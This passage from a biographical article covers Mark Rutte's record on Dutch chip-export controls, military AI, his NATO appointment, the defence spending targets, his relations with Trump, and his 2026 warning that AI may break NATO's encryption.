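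Under the order, a machine that uses 193-nanometre light needs a licence if it can print details of 45 nanometres or less and align a new pattern with an existing one to within 1.50 nanometres. All immersion machines meet the first condition, so whether one needs a licence depends on its alignment accuracy. This is a sensible criterion because chipmakers who split a pattern over several exposures need them to line up almost perfectly.

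| Machine | Smallest detail in one exposure | Dutch controls on exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | about 10 nm | Licences refused since 2019 |
| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | about 36 nm | Licence required from September 2023 |
| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | about 36 nm | Licence required from September 2024, after Rutte left office |

Schreinemacher called the measure "country-neutral", and neither her letter nor the order mentions China, but in practice it restricted sales to Chinese customers. The government allowed ASML to keep shipping the newer DUV machines to them until the end of 2023, and began denying licences in 2024. Before that deadline, it partly withdrew a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).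 The machines cost 80 to 90 million euros each. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the government acted under American pressure.

The controls did little immediate damage to ASML because the long notice period let Chinese chipmakers stock up on equipment before the licence requirement took effect. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 15 percent in 2021 to 29 percent in 2023.

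### Xi's reply

Before the January 2023 agreement, China's foreign ministry objected that trade restrictions would disrupt supply chains and the global economic recovery. When Rutte met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 27 March 2024, Xi told him that "no force can stop the pace of China's scientific and technological development", according to the Chinese state broadcaster, quoted by Quartz.

According to Techzine's *China's Xi Jinping to Dutch prime minister*, Rutte replied that the Netherlands did not want to cut economic ties or harm China's technological development. He told journalists that "we always try to make sure that the impact is limited". This was a reasonable description of how narrowly the cabinet had drawn the list. It fits less well with the aim, which parliament had been told about, of preserving Dutch leadership in the technology, because a country that wants to keep its lead has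 an interest in slowing its competitors.

In April 2024 the United States was urging the Netherlands to go further and stop companies from servicing chipmaking machines that Chinese customers already owned, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Two years later American lawmakers were still pressing for tighter limits on ASML's DUV sales.

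In his recorded explanations of the controls, Rutte cited weapons, dependence and technological leadership. None of these explanations cites AI or a wish to slow its development in China, and neither the March letter nor the June order mentions AI. AI may have come up in the confidential talks, and some of the military uses that worried the cabinet could involve it.

### Military AI and the paper on generative AI

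Rutte had a small part in the first international summit on military AI, REAIM, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. He and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had agreed in Seoul on 17 November 2022 that their countries would host it together. The commitment appears in one sentence of a long joint statement, the Dutch government's *Gezamenlijke verklaring over de totstandkoming van een strategisch partnerschap* (2022).

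The foreign and defence ministries organised the summit, and their ministers, Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, hosted it. Hoekstra opened with three sentences on the promise and risks of AI in war, then revealed that ChatGPT had written them. About 2,000 delegates attended. The participating governments agreed on a call to action for the responsible military use of AI, and a global commission to advise on definitions and governance was announced. The Dutch government's official account, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), does not mention Rutte. When Yoon visited the Netherlands in December 2023, he and Rutte committed to co-hosting the next summit in 2024 and agreed to build a "semiconductor alliance", with a regular dialogue between the governments and a programme to train specialists.

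There is less evidence of Rutte's involvement in the government's paper on generative AI. Ministers Alexandra van Huffelen (digitalisation), Micky Adriaansens (economic affairs) and Robbert Dijkgraaf (education) sent it to parliament in January 2024. The Dutch government's *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024) presents the paper as a response to a motion the House passed in April 2023. According to Computable, members of the cabinet discussed the subject on 6 September 2023 at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence. Rutte may have attended, but no one has documented that he did, or that he shaped the paper.

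### The fall of the cabinet

The cabinet had been a caretaker for six months when the paper appeared. It had resigned on 7 July 2023 over a plan to limit the right of war refugees to bring their families to the Netherlands. Rutte wanted the limit because his own party was pressing him to reduce immigration. ChristenUnie, a Christian party that attaches great importance to family life, refused, and D66 also opposed the plan.

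Opponents accused Rutte of forcing the crisis so that he could campaign on migration. Three days later, as the opposition prepared another motion of no confidence, he told parliament that he would not lead the VVD into the next election and would leave politics once a new cabinet took office. Dilan Yeşilgöz, the justice minister, succeeded him as party leader. In the November election Wilders's PVV came first with 37 seats, and the VVD fell to 24. Forming a new cabinet took so long that Rutte stayed in office until July 2024, so he met Xi as caretaker prime minister.

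### His record on Russia, defence and Trump

In October 2023 Rutte said in a radio interview that he would find the top job at NATO interesting. His dealings with Russia were an important part of his case for the job. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile had shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, 196 of them Dutch. Rutte first concentrated on recovering the bodies from territory held by Russian-backed separatists, and repeatedly phoned Vladimir Putin. In 2018 his government held Russia legally responsible, and in 2020 it took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, in their absence, of murder.

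Rutte supported Ukraine more cautiously before the full-scale Russian invasion than after it. After Dutch voters rejected the European Union's association agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum in 2016, he negotiated a declaration by EU leaders that the agreement promised neither membership nor military assistance. He used the declaration to persuade parliament to ratify the agreement. After February 2022 his government supplied tanks, air defence equipment and money, and in August 2023 the Netherlands and Denmark jointly promised Ukraine F-16 fighter jets. On 1 March 2024 Rutte signed a ten-year security agreement with President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kharkiv.

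Defence spending was the weak point in his candidacy. His first cabinet had cut the budget and disbanded the army's last tank battalions. In 2014, when NATO members pledged to move towards spending 2 percent of GDP on defence, the Netherlands spent about 1.2 percent. It reached 2 percent only in 2024, the year he left office. Some eastern members, which had met the target much earlier, doubted whether he was the right person to demand more from others.

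He had a better claim to be able to work with Donald Trump, who was then running for a second term. At the White House in July 2018, Trump said that failing to reach a trade deal with the EU would still be positive. Rutte interrupted with a laughing "no" and told him it was not positive. At the NATO summit later that month, Trump attacked allies over their defence spending, and Rutte helped calm the argument by crediting Trump with the increases already under way. In Munich in February 2024, Rutte told Europeans to stop complaining about Trump and to spend more on defence for their own sake.

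### How NATO chose him

On 22 February 2024 the United States, Britain, France and Germany backed Rutte. That made him the clear favourite, but any member could still block the appointment. In March the Romanian president, Klaus Iohannis, entered the race, arguing that eastern Europe deserved a larger role in the alliance's leadership.

Rutte visited Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Istanbul on 26 April, and Turkey announced its support three days later. Turkey, which is not an EU member, wanted the next Secretary General to take its security concerns seriously and to keep NATO's interests separate from those of the EU.

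Hungary took longer to support Rutte's candidacy. In 2021 he had said that the country had no place in the EU if it kept a law restricting material about homosexuality for minors, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had not forgotten it. By June 2024 the outgoing Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, had assured Orbán that Hungary would not have to send personnel or money for NATO's support to Ukraine. Rutte agreed in writing to honour this, and on 18 June Orbán dropped his objection. Slovakia announced its support the same day, after discussing the protection of its airspace with Rutte.

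Iohannis withdrew on 20 June 2024, and on 26 June the North Atlantic Council appointed Rutte to succeed Stoltenberg on 1 October. On 2 July Rutte handed over the premiership to Schoof, a former intelligence chief without a party. *NATO Selects a New Secretary General* (2024), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, attributes Rutte's coalitions at home to his negotiating skill. He won the NATO post in much the same way, by finding out what each reluctant government needed and offering an assurance it could accept.

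## NATO Secretary General, from October 2024

### The "wartime mindset" and the 5 percent commitment

Rutte had been in office for five weeks when Trump won a second term in November 2024. On 12 December, in his first major speech as Secretary General, he told an audience in Brussels that NATO was not ready for what could be coming in four to five years, and that it was time to "shift to a wartime mindset". He was mainly calling for more defence spending and arms production. He said European countries spent up to a quarter of their national income on pensions, health and social security, and that he wanted a small fraction of that for defence.

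In January 2025 Trump demanded that members spend 5 percent of GDP on defence. Not even the United States spent that much, and Rutte looked for a way of counting that would make the target achievable. Schoof disclosed in May that Rutte had written to the member governments proposing 3.5 percent for the armed forces and 1.5 percent for related spending by 2032. The leaders adopted this split in The Hague on 25 June 2025 but set the deadline at 2035.

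| Part of the commitment | What counts |
|---|---|
| At least 3.5 percent of GDP | Core defence, such as troops and weapons |
| Up to 1.5 percent of GDP | Cyber security, protection of pipelines and other infrastructure, roads and bridges that can carry heavy military vehicles, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry |

A country with a GDP of 1,000 billion euros met the old 2 percent target by spending 20 billion a year. It now has to spend 35 billion on core defence, and can count up to 15 billion of defence-related spending towards the new target. The second part is easier to meet, because a government can include a bridge it would have built anyway. Members may also count their support for Ukraine's defence. They must submit annual plans, and the leaders agreed to review the targets in 2029.

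Trump called the outcome a "monumental win" for the United States, according to The Brussels Times' *'Stronger and more lethal'*. Spain nearly prevented it because its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, maintained that 2.1 percent would pay for everything NATO asked of his country. Rutte gave him a letter confirming that Spain could choose its own path to the military capabilities it had promised, and Sánchez let the declaration pass. Rutte then said publicly that Spain would need 3.5 percent. He had also used a written assurance to resolve Orbán's objection to his appointment, but he and Spain interpreted this one differently.

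### Greenland and the Iran war

In Berlin on 11 December 2025, Rutte gave a darker version of his Brussels speech. He began by describing how his predecessor Manfred Wörner drove through the night to see the Berlin Wall come down, then warned that NATO was Russia's next target (Rutte, 2025, *Keynote speech*). The German news service Table.Media found his words remarkably clear, but noted in Security.Table's *Consequences of US security strategy* (2025) that he still did not criticise the United States, which had just published a security strategy hostile to much of European policy.

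In January 2026 the most serious threat to NATO's unity came from the United States, its largest member. Trump wanted the country to acquire Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, another NATO member. Several European countries sent small groups of soldiers to the island that month, and Trump threatened eight countries with tariffs. On 21 January he met Rutte at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Afterwards he dropped the tariff threat and announced the "framework" of a deal on Greenland and the Arctic.

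Rutte said that Danish sovereignty had not come up in his conversation with Trump and that he had no mandate to negotiate for Denmark. The two men released no text at the time, so it is hard to judge what he offered. One result was Arctic Sentry, which Rutte presented on 11 February and which brings members' separate military activities in the far north together under NATO. According to NATO's transcript of his press conference, he expected it to give the alliance a more cohesive picture of the region, so that it could close gaps quickly. It answered Trump's argument that nobody was protecting the Arctic, without requiring Denmark to give up any territory.

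Some Europeans concluded from the episode that they should depend less on Washington. On 26 January, Rutte told members of the European Parliament that Europe could not defend itself without the United States, and wished "good luck" to anyone who thought otherwise (Associated Press, *NATO chief wishes 'good luck'*, 2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, replied that Europeans could and must take charge of their own security.

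By early March the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Trump was angry at how little other NATO members helped. He called allies "cowards" and wrote that NATO was a "paper tiger" without the United States, according to Fine Day Radio's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe's and Canada's defence spending*. Yeni Şafak's *NATO chief says alliance shifting to implementation phase ahead of Ankara summit* (2026) reported that in June Rutte welcomed a peace deal between Washington and Tehran. The conflict was still on the agenda when he met Trump in November.

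### The Ankara summit and the figures

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, while the United States was reducing its military role in Europe. On the eve of the summit, Rutte demanded "clear, concrete and credible plans" from every member to reach the spending targets (Associated Press, *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets*, 2026). He also said that Europe and Canada were "on a trajectory to equalize" their spending with that of the United States (Rahn, *NATO chief boasts European spending ahead of key summit*, Deutsche Welle, 2026).

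In his annual report in March, Rutte put the real growth in European and Canadian defence spending in 2025 at 20 percent, according to Reuters. NATO's July figures put it at 19 percent. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) gives the 2025 total as more than 570 billion dollars in 2021 prices, which implies about 90 billion more than in 2024. It adds that on current trends Europe and Canada could overtake the United States in the coming years. NATO officials told the think tank's researchers that European members and Canada had already filled almost 90 percent of the air defence gap left when Washington reassigned American units.

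According to NATO's account of the Ankara summit, Rutte said that total defence and security spending already stood at around 4 percent of GDP, one year into a ten-year effort to reach 5 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with the old 2 percent target, which covered only defence budgets, because it includes the new category of related spending. If members counted the full 1.5 percent allowed in that category, only 2.5 percent went to core defence. Spending also varied between members. According to Fine Day Radio's report, only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia were above 3.5 percent in 2025, while Spain, Canada and Belgium were at 2 percent.

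### The dispute over his praise of Trump

On his way to The Hague in June 2025, Trump posted a private message in which Rutte congratulated him on his "decisive action in Iran", the American bombing of nuclear sites that month. Rutte also promised that Europe would pay "in a BIG way" and that this would be Trump's win. The next day, Trump compared Israel and Iran to children fighting in a schoolyard, and Rutte said "Daddy has to sometimes use strong language".

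Critics say this exceeds his remit. They argue that a Secretary General speaks for 32 governments and should not endorse one leader's policies where the others disagree, as they did over Iran. Journalists have also asked whether he plays down the damage. In February 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, stayed away from a meeting of NATO defence ministers. A BBC reporter pointed out that 16 former American ambassadors to NATO and former supreme commanders had felt the need to defend the alliance in a joint statement, and asked Rutte why he was not worried. Rutte replied by asking whether the reporter had read the speech by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, according to NATO's transcript.

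On 26 March, Lorne Cook of the Associated Press asked Rutte how the alliance could be so strong when one member had designs on Greenland and called the others cowards, according to NATO's transcript. Rutte began his reply with what he believed would not have happened without the current American administration. He had made this argument more fully in Davos in January, when he said that Spain, Italy, Belgium, Canada and other large economies would never have reached 2 percent in 2025 without Trump.

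The figures support part of this. Every member met the 2 percent target in 2025, and several of the last to reach it are far from Russia and had raised spending slowly even after the invasion of Ukraine. The 5 percent figure also came from Trump, and no European government had proposed it as a common target.

European and Canadian defense spending began accelerating before Trump returned to office. In June 2024 NATO estimated that it would rise by about 18 percent that year, nearly as fast as in 2025, and that 23 members would reach 2 percent of GDP. In Trump's first term, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it had grown by around 4 to 6 percent a year. The invasion therefore looks like the main cause, and Trump's pressure probably did most to raise spending in the countries that lagged behind.

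Rutte's argument also fails to establish that praising Trump made allies spend more, even if Trump's threats did. The better argument for praising him is that it keeps the United States in the alliance and gets Trump to listen to Rutte when something goes wrong, as with the Greenland tariffs. But the benefits have not lasted long. Around the Ankara summit, Trump was again complaining about Iran, burden-sharing and Greenland, according to Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026).

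A meeting at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence, on 25 November 2026 also showed how little control Rutte has over what Trump does with his goodwill. The two men issued a joint statement, and NATO's version stressed the importance of Russia avoiding any action that might expand the war. *Trump Adds Two Words That Change Meaning of NATO Statement* (King, 2026) compares this with the version Trump posted, *A JOINT STATEMENT* (Trump, 2026), which applies this to "Russia and Ukraine". Trump thus published, under Rutte's name, a sentence that treated Ukraine, the invaded country, the same as Russia.

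### Speed over perfection

Rutte's statements on technology mostly follow from his case for spending. At Davos in January 2025, panel moderator Nicholas Thompson asked him which technological change would most affect the balance of power. Rutte chose drones, according to NATO's transcript. He said that Ukrainian drones costing $400 were destroying Russian tanks worth millions, and that AI would also transform how armies fight.

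Rutte said Ukraine would put a weapon into service when it rated six or seven out of ten, while NATO members waited for a nine or a ten. "Speed is of the essence, not perfection," he argued, because members that innovated too slowly would have to spend even more. Ukraine had to introduce new technology every two weeks to stay ahead, and Russia copied it in another two. He blamed the delay in applying AI on bureaucracies that were used to buying tanks, jets and ships from large manufacturers and found it hard to work with start-ups.

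At Davos, Rutte did not distinguish between cheap drones and software that many commanders rely on at once. The argument is strong for the drones, since an army that loses one can send another and correct the fault in the next batch. It is weaker for the software, because a fault there may stay hidden until it matters.

Asked at the end how to save Western democracy, he said that AI was "on balance" very good news for it because it gave people access to a huge amount of wisdom and information. He said many of his friends had given up Google for AI tools. He thought voters were moving to the extremes because centrist parties had no answers on migration or on combining climate policy with a competitive economy, and that AI had nothing to do with it. This is a thin argument about democracy, because he considered how AI helps people find information but not how it could help a government or party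 mislead or watch them.

Five months later, at an industry forum in The Hague on the eve of the 2025 summit, he emphasized production volume more. He said it was unthinkable that Russia, with an economy 25 times smaller than NATO's, should outproduce the alliance, and that NATO had to win a "new war of production". He did not mention AI. According to NATO's transcript, he announced that members had just agreed to create "innovation ranges", where armed forces can try out new technology. He also repeated his maxim that the better should not be the enemy of the good, but now applied it to cooperation between NATO and the European Union. Both need unanimity for many decisions, so he preferred to work with the 80 or 90 percent of countries that wanted to move faster rather than spend all his time on one or two laggards.

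In Ankara in 2026, Rutte cited new contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for drones, refuelling aircraft and surveillance systems, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw (2026). On 12 November he addressed an industry forum in Rome organised by the American mission to NATO and the US Department of Commerce. NATO's report presents his message as a call for closer transatlantic defence cooperation. Such cooperation suits an alliance in which many European members buy American weapons, but it is harder to reconcile with the French wish for a more independent European defence industry.

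### DIANA, Maven and the adoption plan

Other people made the decisions behind much of NATO's work on new technology in these years. DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, gives start-ups grants, advice and access to test centres for products with both civilian and military uses. NATO leaders, including Rutte, agreed to create it in June 2021, when Stoltenberg was Secretary General. It began its first programmes in 2023. At Davos, Rutte cited DIANA as NATO's way of reaching small companies, but admitted that this was "not easy".

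NATO's most important AI purchase of 2025 was the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports on one screen. Machine-learning models pick out objects of possible military interest, and staff use the results to follow a battle, plan operations and select targets. Maven grew out of a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which buys the alliance's computer systems, finalised the contract on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs NATO's military operations.

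The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, which is very fast by NATO's standards. Rutte had called for this kind of speed, but the agency and the military command made the purchase, and there is no sign that he chose the system or the supplier. The purchase also made NATO's command more dependent on a single American company.

Member states' leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan at the summit in The Hague. Under the plan, members should generally bring new technology into service within 24 months and accept more risk in testing and buying it. Rutte played a larger part here, since he had argued for these changes and chaired the summit. However, he cannot enforce the plan, because national defence ministries buy most of NATO's equipment and each decides how much risk to accept.

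### The encryption warning

On 7 December 2026 Rutte told journalists in Brussels that AI might break NATO's encryption earlier than expected. NATO's members use encrypted networks to direct operations and share intelligence. Rutte said people had thought this would happen only once quantum technology was fully available, but were now saying it could happen sooner. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka ittifakın şifreleme sistemlerini beklenenden daha erken kırabilir*, which relays the *Financial Times*, he said NATO had already taken the danger extremely seriously and now had an extra incentive to stay a step ahead.

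Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. A large quantum computer could do it quickly. Post-quantum encryption therefore uses other mathematical problems, which researchers expect to be hard for quantum computers too. AI creates a different danger, because a model might discover a mathematical shortcut that works on existing computers.

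The immediate cause of Rutte's remarks was a warning on 2 December from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The agency urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption at once, because AI companies had privately reported discoveries that affected systems in use. It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported the call in a joint statement, according to Henriques (2026), in *NATO leva "muito a sério" a ameaça que a IA representa*.

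It is unclear how urgent the danger is. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes further than the evidence allows, since no company has publicly announced such a break. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Fear*, reported that American officials said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, sees a contradiction between that reassurance and the NSA's tone, but both can be right, because secrets that must stay safe for twenty years need protection long before anyone can read them.

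The only discovery a company had described publicly complicates the NSA's advice. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two standards for post-quantum encryption, which everyone is supposed to adopt. Independent cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Still, new standards may also turn out to have weaknesses, so the NSA asked for "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one algorithm quickly with another.

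This advice also limits where Rutte's rule about speed can apply. Manufacturers build some encryption into equipment for its whole working life, and the NSA warned that buying the wrong equipment now could leave lasting vulnerabilities and require costly replacements. A member that buys a six-out-of-ten radio with weak encryption today may have to keep that encryption for decades. In the reported remarks, Rutte did not address this conflict or give a date by which NATO would replace its own encryption.

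He also said that a human must always be involved in the use of AI, so that people keep control of the whole process. NATO already had a similar policy. In 2021, its members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, which require "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Reports of Rutte's remarks do not make clear whether by human involvement he meant that a person approves every strike, or that a person supervises a system that selects and attacks targets by itself and can intervene if something goes wrong. They also do not indicate whether he would rule out AI altogether for any weapons or decisions. At Davos, he spoke about how to apply AI faster and proposed no limits on its military use. Any binding limit would have to come from the member states, which decide what their own forces may use.
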